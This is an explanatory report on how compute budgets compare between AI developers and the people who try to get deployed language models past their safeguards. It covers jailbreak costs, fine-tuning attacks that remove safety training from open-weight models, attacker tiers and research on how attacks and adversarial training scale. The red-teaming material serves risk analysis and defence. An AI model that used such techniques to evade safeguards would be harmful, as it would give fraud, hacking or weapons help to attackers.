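# Compute gaps between AI developers and the adversaries of deployed language models

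## What does unequal access to compute mean for a deployed model?

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. It is deployed once people outside the company that developed it can use it. Most of these people want help with ordinary work, but some want help with fraud or hacking, and a very few might want help with weapons that kill on a large scale. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse, and people who want the forbidden help look for ways around them.

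A developer's larger budget does not by itself keep adversaries from getting past a deployed model's safeguards. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. But in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a round of tests by the safety research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that their toolkit could find a reliable way past one flagship model's safeguards for about $58.

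### Compute and its price

Compute is computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication, in hours of processor time, or in money. The work runs on specialised AI chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Cloud companies rent the same chips by the hour to anyone who can pay, so a developer and an attacker differ mainly in how many chips they can afford and for how long.

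A short calculation shows what a single exchange with a model costs. Models handle text in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. For every token, each parameter in use contributes one multiplication and one addition, which gives a rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion of them, so it needs about 44 billion FLOP per token, the figure that *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on the cost of automated decisions, also gives. Suppose a user submits 8,000 tokens, roughly a dozen pages, and gets 1,000 tokens back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same proportions to stand for general usage. Then:

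- 9,000 tokens × 44 billion FLOP = 396 trillion FLOP.
- An Nvidia H100 chip can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second on paper, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the exchange takes 0.2 seconds of one chip.
- Two cloud providers listed the H100 at $3.99 an hour in October 2026, when the firm IntuitionLabs checked their prices. At that rate 0.2 seconds costs about a fiftieth of a cent.

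The true cost is higher, partly because the rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more work as the text grows longer. Chips also run below their rated speed. Epoch AI found 65% efficiency for the arithmetic when it fitted its cost model to 111 real runs. Writing the answer is slower than reading the prompt because the chips must fetch the weights from memory again at each step. The provider also wants a profit. The cloud company Together AI charges $0.20 per million input tokens for this Qwen model, so the 8,000-token prompt costs $0.0016, about eight times the bare rental cost of the arithmetic.

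Even so, one dollar pays for the model to read more than 600 such prompts. The most capable models cost more, but a handful of questions is still cheap. *LLM-as-Jev* reports a cost of $2,477 for a million short decisions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about a quarter of a cent each. A single attempt at misuse therefore costs almost nothing, and the greater demands on an attacker are the number of attempts and the skill and time that go into them.

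### Hosted models and open weights

How much an attacker can do with a given budget depends first on their access to the model. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, so its weights are out of the attacker's reach. The attacker can send requests and read the answers like any other user, as often as the provider allows, and can vary the wording or open new accounts. The provider sees every request and can filter traffic to and from the model, close accounts, and ship a repair to all users at once. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that this service can override the model's safety training.

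Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own or rented chips, and change them. No filter or log applies unless the attacker installs one. The only safeguards that remain after release are those the developer built into the weights, namely refusal training and any gaps in dangerous knowledge left by filtering the training data. The developer also cannot take the model back. Hosting websites can delete the file, which stops many casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated ones can get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

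Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. For misuse, the most important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded, because the developer can no longer control how the model is used once they are. They also put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. An attacker whose request a hosted model refuses can therefore often wait and get a similar ability later from an open-weight model, whose use nobody supervises.

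Attackers who use an open-weight model must supply the compute themselves. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Based on the memory sizes that Epoch AI lists, it takes at least three of Nvidia's GB200 chips just to hold them in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, which people with far less skill can then download.

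### Safeguards and the attacks on them

In refusal training, developers train the model itself on examples and human ratings until it declines harmful requests. They also include known attacks so that it learns to resist them. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as "cat and mouse", because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Its designers must choose how readily it blocks them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an account of the safeguards on one of the company's Claude models, describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

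Developers monitor use after the fact. Anthropic, for instance, runs more powerful classifiers offline than in real time to find successful and attempted jailbreaks. Account-level monitoring searches for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. It may help catch a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces that would each pass a check on a single exchange. Developers usually combine these measures, an approach they call defence in depth.

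A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, typically by disguising the request or its purpose. Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or of attempts on which they work. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, but each study sets its own threshold. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains, whereas Anthropic has described detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

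In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker changes the model's weights rather than its prompts, training it further until it stops refusing or regains dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove. A small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training, according to the research that Tse and colleagues review.

Developers also red-team their own systems, which means attacking them, or inviting others to, to find weaknesses before an adversary does. Many of the bypasses they find would hurt nobody, so the people who sort the findings need a notion of uplift, which is the harm an adversary can do with the model beyond what their other tools allow. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, a jailbroken model that discovered Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021 would have earned a serious rating. The same discovery today would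 rate zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

### Who the attackers are

A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. Compute is not a separate attribute because it comes with money and infrastructure, and an attacker with plenty of either can still lack the knowledge of biology needed to use a model's answer. Zhang objects that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to tell what a passed safety test has ruled out.

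Four kinds of adversary recur in discussions of misuse. Hobbyists break safeguards out of curiosity or for reputation. One of them, who posts as Pliny the Liberator, said after Fable 5's release in June 2026 that the model had provided useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Criminal groups want money and have used AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail. A cheap, poorly guarded model may serve them as well as the best one. States have salaried staff and can wait for years. Timm and colleagues report that states have already used models for offensive cyberattacks, among other things. The fourth kind is the lone actor or small ideological group that seeks mass harm. Timm and colleagues also note that lone actors have used models in planning shootings and bombings. Such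 a person may have no more compute than a hobbyist and less practice at getting round safeguards, but a single success could kill a great many people.

Tse and colleagues instead rank attackers by skill and compute, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to actors whose resources match a developer's. A threat model needs both rankings, because an attacker's resources limit how strong an attack they can mount, while their motive determines what they would count as success. A hobbyist can stop after one striking screenshot, but a fraudster needs help repeatedly, and someone trying to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, including ones they don't know to ask.

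### Where the contest is lopsided

The developer has more compute than an attacker but must spread it over all its users, while the attacker can spend a whole budget on one question. Epoch AI cites Google's statement that it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, which is about 100 trillion tokens a day. If a company with that traffic spent a million dollars a day on screening, it would have one cent for every million tokens, or less than a hundredth of a cent for the 9,000-token exchange above.

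This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. A developer can train a classifier once and use it to protect every exchange, saving heavier checks for traffic that already looks suspicious. However, the number of mistakes grows with the number of users. If each exchange were 9,000 tokens long, Google's traffic would be about 130,000 exchanges a second, and a classifier that wrongly blocked one in a hundred would block 1,300 every second. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows how large this problem can get. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. More compute can make a classifier more accurate, but it doesn't help users who have already been wrongly blocked.

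An attacker can also fail many times and still succeed. Zhang writes that in cybersecurity, attackers need one successful exploit while defenders must guard against every possible route. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a safeguard holds 999 times in 1,000, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and at Together AI's price the input for a thousand long prompts costs $1.60. Every system that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested by its first trends report remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible".

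The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they seldom are. A thousand rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. The formula also works in the defender's favour wherever attempts leave traces. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making a thousand attempts on a single account without losing it. One success may be enough for a hobbyist who wants a screenshot, but it is often not enough for a weapons project, because a novice can recognise a refusal and try again but may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

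Once someone has done the work of finding a jailbreak, others can copy it with no effort. Anthropic's draft scale scores this separately, with the highest score for a technique that is already public and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. On a hosted model, copied prompts stop working once the provider patches them. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but rewrote them because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. The underlying trick usually still works with new wording. A repair to a hosted model also reaches every user. After researchers at Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms in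 routine coding. Open weights can't be repaired this way, so a copy without safeguards works for as long as somebody keeps the file.

A developer's larger budget should help most when an attacker has to search for a long time under observation. It should help much less when a stranger can paste in a prompt that somebody else found, or download a model that somebody else has altered. Most real cases fall between these, and it is hard to say whether the larger budget will decide the outcome for a given model and adversary.

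## How much compute can developers, states, criminals and hobbyists bring to bear?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A hobbyist who rents one H100 for a weekend at the October 2026 list price of $3.99 an hour spends about $190. Criminal groups and states fall in between, and their budgets are harder to determine because few of them publish accounts.

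### Developers

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Developers use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. For December 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI lab and 600,000 at SpaceXAI. These figures are rough because developers rarely disclose their chips, and Epoch AI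 often has to work back from electricity use or spending. The plausible range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. The figures are also nearly a year old, and OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in each of the two years before December 2025.

Large developers also pay less per hour, though the discount is modest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year. If it grew by a steady percentage each month, it averaged about 900,000, so OpenAI paid roughly $2 per H100-equivalent hour. That is about half the $3.99 list price, but part of the difference comes from a rise of around 30% in hourly prices in early 2026.

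Even a developer pays extra for short-term compute. Anthropic's amended share prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), puts $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, about half of the total in You's analysis. The company says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has since committed about $895 billion to future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

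Little of this capacity is idle, so developers have to divert compute from other work to run safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve users.

### States

The best public figures on state hacking budgets are old. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. It also reports that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, a figure that traces back to a defector's account in 2015. These budgets pay for people and tools as well as processors, and the American one excludes the intelligence agencies. The $3.7 billion would pay for only about five weeks of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate.

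A state can also draw on chips bought outside its hacking budget. Companies own most of the world's AI chips, and five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's supply, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. All other companies and governments together held fewer than 6 million. National shares are less certain. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, an unsigned web page, puts the United States at roughly 75% and China at about 15%. If that is roughly right, China has around 3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

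The firms that own the chips in a country have customers to serve, so its intelligence services can't automatically use those chips. But the government can buy time on them or compel a firm to help. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A government might also use that power to get a version of a capable model without safeguards from a developer under its jurisdiction, so that it wouldn't need to jailbreak the model.

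The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. Export controls can slow a country that wants to train a rival to the best models, because that takes very many chips. They do much less to stop an attack on a deployed model. For example, a jailbreak attempt on a hosted model runs on the provider's chips, so the attacker needs only a laptop and an account.

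### Criminal groups and stolen access

Criminals must usually make a profit, so their revenue limits what they can spend. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $814 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. The 2024 total would have paid for about a week of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Fraud brings in more money. The FBI's complaint centre logged $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime of all kinds in 2024. Actual compute budgets must be far below either total, because many groups share the money, each has members to pay and proceeds to launder, and compute is worth buying only if it brings in at least as much as it costs.

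Some criminals use models at other people's expense. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, coined the word "LLMjacking" for the use of stolen credentials to access a victim's large language model. The credential may be an API key, the secret string a program sends to identify its account, or a cloud login. Whoever holds it can send requests that the provider bills to the victim. Sysdig also describes thieves who search the internet for model servers that their owners left open, check how good the access is, and resell it through Telegram and Discord.

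MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported in 2024 that a theft of compute could cost the victim as much as $100,000 a day, and that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. According to Business Standard (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike found that gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques it observed from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. That percentage doesn't measure how much compute thieves take.

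A thief with a stolen API key can send requests at the victim's expense, but the key does not remove the provider's safeguards. Classifiers still check every exchange unless the provider has relaxed them for that customer. The theft does help hide the thief, because the requests are mixed with the victim's ordinary traffic and any investigation starts with the wrong person. A hijacked cloud account that can rent chips is more useful in one respect, because the thief can use the chips to run an open-weight model without a filter. In both cases, access lasts only until someone notices the charges.

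### Hobbyists and lone actors

A hobbyist's own hardware is often a gaming graphics card. Nvidia launched its top consumer model, the GeForce RTX 5090, in January 2025 at $1,999, though shops have often charged more. Its 32 gigabytes of memory limit the size of the models it can run. If a model is compressed to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the card can hold at most about 60 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the chip also needs working space. Training takes more memory. The standard method uses roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the data needed to update them, which limits the card to about 2 billion parameters. Methods that train only a small set of added weights allow the card to handle considerably larger models.

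For the price of the gaming card, the same person could rent an H100 for about 500 hours. Renting also makes it possible to run models too large for the card. Kimi K2.6, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would need 16 of these gaming cards but fits on a standard server of eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At $3.99 per chip per hour, the server costs about $32 an hour, so a hobbyist can afford to run the model for an evening but not for a year.

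Lone actors who want to cause mass harm buy at the same prices.

| Actor | Resource | Amount | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chips in use | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Planned compute spending | about $50 billion a year | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Compute spending | nearly $10 billion a quarter | July–September 2026 | Josh You |
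| US Department of Defense | Cyber operations budget | at least $3.7 billion a year | 2020 | RAND |
| North Korea | Alleged cyber spending | $400–800 million a year | 2015 | RAND |
| All ransomware groups | Payments from victims | $814 million a year | 2024 | Chainalysis |
| Thieves of model access | Charges to one victim | up to $100,000 a day | 2024 | MSSP Alert |
| Hobbyist or lone actor | High-end gaming card | $1,999 | January 2025 | Nvidia |
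| Hobbyist or lone actor | One rented H100 | $3.99 an hour | October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |

### RAND's five attacker tiers

Annual budgets are a poor guide to the resources behind any single attack, because a state divides its money among many targets. RAND therefore sorted operations, rather than organisations, into five "operational capacity" tiers, OC1 to OC5. Each tier includes everything the lower ones can do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged. The last column below, added here, is a judgement about where the four adversaries belong.

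| Tier | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Nearest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | up to $1,000 | Most hobbyists and lone actors |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | up to $10,000 | Skilled hobbyists, individual criminals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | up to $1 million | Organised criminal groups, well-funded terrorist groups |
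| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | up to $10 million | States, in standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations |

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At $10 million each, these would cost about $1 billion, well within the Pentagon's 2020 budget. A single OC5 operation has a budget of $1 billion, all of which would buy only about nine days of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate.

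RAND built these tiers to describe the theft of model weights and put misuse through legitimate access outside its scope, so they fit jailbreaking imperfectly. A weight thief has to break into a guarded network, and much of what separates a high tier from a low one is the ability to do that, for example by intercepting communications or planting devices in a building. A jailbreaker already has an account, and these abilities don't help with writing prompts, so the advantage of OC4 over OC2 may be smaller for jailbreaking than for theft. FAR.AI estimated that a reliable bypass of one flagship model costs about $58, which is well within the OC1 budget, though FAR.AI's researchers had much more skill than the amateur RAND had in mind.

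Stolen access also makes the cash limits less meaningful. One victim owed $30,000 after three hours, which is three times the whole OC2 budget, and the thief may have paid nothing.

The tiers also leave out how many attackers there are. RAND rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and noted that the chance of at least one success is higher when many people try. There are far more hobbyists than intelligence agencies, so a developer might reasonably worry about OC1 attackers as well as the stronger ones in OC5.

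### What $100, $10,000 and $10 million buy

The table below converts three budgets into H100 hours and model queries, using the prices given earlier from IntuitionLabs, Together AI and *LLM-as-Jev*. A long prompt is 8,000 tokens, and its price excludes any charge for the answer. Each column assumes the attacker spends the whole budget on that item.

| Budget | H100 hours | The same hours as a fleet | Largest model trained from scratch | Long prompts to Qwen3-235B | Short decisions by GPT-5.6 Sol |
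|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | One chip for a day | 0.5 billion parameters | 62,500 | 40,000 |
| $10,000 | 2,500 | One chip for 15 weeks | 5.5 billion parameters | 6.25 million | 4 million |
| $10 million | 2.5 million | 286 chips for a year | 170 billion parameters | 6.25 billion | 4 billion |

The training column is based on H100s running at 40% of their theoretical peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to change it. A common recipe uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP. Because the compute needed rises with the square of the model's size, a hundred times the money trains a model only ten times as large.

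Few attackers would want to spend their money this way, because developers of open-weight models have already paid for the training and give the models away. With $10,000, an attacker could instead run Kimi K2.6 on the eight-chip server for about 13 days.

All three budgets are tiny compared with a developer's fleet. The largest, $10 million, buys 2.5 million chip-hours, which would keep the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 busy for less than an hour and a half. The budgets still pay for far more model output than a conversation contains. Even $100 pays for 40,000 short decisions, more than most people could read in a month of full-time work. The $10 million budget would pay for 4 billion queries, or 127 every second for a year, and an attacker would have trouble hiding that much traffic from a provider.

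The $10 million row is also a generous estimate of the attacker's compute. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, so its budget is $100,000 per person. If that has to cover wages, little is left for processors.

### What the budgets leave out

Money is a weak measure of skill. Someone who understands how classifiers fail may need a few dozen attempts, while a novice with $10,000 in credit may never succeed. A budget for one operation can also understate the resources a state brings to it because, as RAND points out, a state with tools and infrastructure already in place pays much less for its next attack than the full cost of developing one.

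Attackers differ as much in patience as in money. RAND describes amateurs who work for days and top-priority state teams that work for years. A team with a year can test slowly and wait for a better model, while someone who loses interest after a weekend is limited to what works now.

Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. A criminal group depends on repeat income, so losing its accounts hurts it. A hobbyist with a career may stop at the first warning. State hackers often have legal protection in their own country. A lone actor who expects to die or go to prison has little reason to fear a provider's logs, although the logs may still help someone stop the attack in time.

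Finally, an attacker has to be able to use the answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen training methods are useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry them out, though a thief without these could still sell them. This limit matters more for weapons. A fraudster can send a well-written scam message within a minute of receiving it, but a person who extracts a correct biological procedure still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The sums in the tables above don't measure any of these.

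## Does extra compute help the attacker or the defender more?

When both sides increase their compute at the same rate, the attacker has so far gained more. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much each side gained from extra compute on models of many sizes. At every size, when the defender doubled their compute, the attacker could keep pace by less than doubling theirs. The team also found that larger models became harder to attack after being trained to resist, which might favour developers in the long run. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, which also produced the $58 estimate.

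### How success grows with attack compute

Howe and colleagues experimented on two families of open-weight models. Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which are easy to compare because its developers trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is more capable, and they tested it at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of these models into classifiers that choose between two labels. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more harmless of two AI answers and checking whether two passwords match. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Success is easy to define for classification, because an attack works if it changes a correct label to a wrong one.

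All three attacks in the study add a short string of tokens to the input, and an attacker with more compute can search longer for a string that works. The simplest attack tries random strings. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to calculate which changes are most likely to cause an error, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. The third, BEAST, builds the string one token at a time and doesn't need the weights.

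Attack success rose smoothly with compute. If *ρ* is the success rate and *κ* the compute spent, the results lie roughly on a straight line:

log₁₀(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) = *a* × log₁₀ *κ* + *b*

The fraction *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) gives the odds of success, and the logarithm of the odds is the logit. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so it can't follow a straight line for long, but the logit has no such limits. A success rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 and a logit of −1.69. At 50% the logit is 0, and at 98% it is +1.69. Solving the equation for *ρ* gives an S-shaped curve:

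*ρ* = 10<sup>*b*</sup>*κ*<sup>*a*</sup> / (1 + 10<sup>*b*</sup>*κ*<sup>*a*</sup>)

The exponent *a* sets how quickly success rises with compute. While success is rare, *ρ* is close to 10<sup>*b*</sup>*κ*<sup>*a*</sup>, so doubling the success rate takes twice the compute if *a* = 1 and four times the compute if *a* = 0.5. Going from 2% to 50% success raises the odds 49-fold, which takes 49 times the compute if *a* = 1 and about 2,400 times if *a* = 0.5. When success is close to 100%, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to *κ*<sup>−*a*</sup>, so more compute always helps the attacker, but by less and less.

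Repeating an attempt many times can produce a similar curve. The formula given earlier for *n* independent attempts assumed that each had the same chance of working, so the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially. But some requests are much harder to get answered than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models the chance as varying across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Averaged over that distribution, the share of requests still unanswered after *n* attempts shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* is small if many requests are nearly unbreakable. With *α* = 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unanswered share only tenfold, because the easy requests are answered early and the hard ones remain.

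### What size and training do for the defender

Making a model larger doesn't reliably make it harder to attack. In classifying film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in detecting spam, the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task about the length of words, size made no difference. Size did help on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models already had safety training, and larger models learn more from each example.

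Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the defender attacks their own model, adds the attacked examples with their correct labels to the ordinary training data, and trains the model on the mixture. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

Both the attack and the defence used little compute. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% as much compute for adversarial training as for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An attack that had worked half the time then worked less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, this defence takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or nine minutes on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. The attack took a tenth as much compute for each email, or just under a minute.

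Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because each example takes more compute to process. They also resisted some changes in tactic better. After training on attack strings at the end of the input, the large models resisted most strings placed slightly earlier, while small models improved slowly or not at all. But no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. This is a serious weakness, because a developer can't know every future tactic.

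### The slope and the head start

Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach it against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. Every model size had a slope below 1, which favors the attacker, and the slope was even lower when the attacker used a tactic that the training had not covered.

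A slope of *s* means the attack compute needed is *c* × (defence compute)<sup>*s*</sup>, where *c* is a constant. For example, if *s* = 0.5 and the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 100<sup>0.5</sup> = 10 times as much to get the same result.

A developer with a large enough head start can still win under this rule. Suppose the first dollar of defence forces the attacker to spend one dollar, so *c* = 1. The table shows how much the developer must then spend to raise the cost of an attack to each of the three budgets from the previous section. In the last column, a better defensive method makes every attack 100 times as expensive, so *c* = 100.

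| Attacker's budget | Defence needed, slope 0.5 | Defence needed, slope 0.9 | Defence needed, slope 0.5 and better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | $170 | $1 |
| $10,000 | $100 million | $28,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $100 trillion | $60 million | $10 billion |

With a slope of 0.5, the developer has to spend 100 times as much as a $100 attacker and 10,000 times as much as a $10,000 attacker. A company that spends close to $40 billion a year on compute could afford both. Defending against the $10 million operation would take ten million times the attacker's spending, which no company can afford. These results are very sensitive to the assumptions. A slope of 0.9 brings the largest bill down to $60 million, and the better method cuts every bill in the second column by a factor of 10,000. When the slope is well below 1, a developer gains more from improving the method than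 from spending more on the old one.

A developer's head start also shrinks if both sides' compute budgets keep growing. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If its spending on defence grew at the same rate, a slope of 0.5 would double the compute needed for an attack each year. An attacker whose compute also grew fourfold a year would then halve its shortfall each year, and could close a thousandfold gap in ten years. An attacker with a fixed budget would fall further behind.

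The plot leaves out one advantage for the defender, because Howe and colleagues count the attacker's compute for only one input. Someone who needs answers to 200 questions might have to spend that much compute 200 times, unless they find a universal jailbreak.

The experiments also differed from production systems in several ways. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, most of the models only chose between two labels, and the strongest attack needed access to the weights. Howe and colleagues point out that commercial developers probably combine adversarial training with separate filters and other defences. Attackers in the experiments also didn't risk losing an account for repeated attempts. The results are most relevant to the classifiers that screen traffic, since those also assign labels. But flipping one label is much easier than getting correct answers to a long series of technical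 questions. The slope for a commercial system with several layers of defence could be above or below 1.

### Whether larger models shift the balance

Each model size in the study has its own line, and the lines for larger models are higher, meaning that an attack takes more compute for a given amount of defence. A developer can therefore move to a higher line by training a larger model, as well as move along the current line by adding defence. Howe and colleagues argue that if the lines keep rising with model size, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

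A reanalysis of their data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives this some support. The adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success against the Pythia classifiers below 10% grew as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). A model 100 times larger would need about 16 times as much compute for defence but 100 times as much for pretraining, so defence would fall to about a sixth of its former share of the budget. Canale does not claim that this holds for frontier models, and the training recipe varied with model size, which may have affected the exponent.

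How much a larger model helps the defender also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots risk-compute curves, which show the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered as its total FLOP increase. Its main measure is the average compute used per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. From the 0.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this compute rose 20-fold for GCG, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion FLOP. For an attack that wraps each request in a ready-made template, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8 trillion to 23 trillion. Within ten queries, the templates still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model.

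This much compute costs very little. Even 400 trillion FLOP is about one second of an H100 at 40% of its peak, or a tenth of a cent at October's list price. A 20-fold increase would hardly deter a hobbyist. The researchers tested small models and no hosted frontier systems, so the figures can't be used to estimate what it costs to jailbreak a commercial model.

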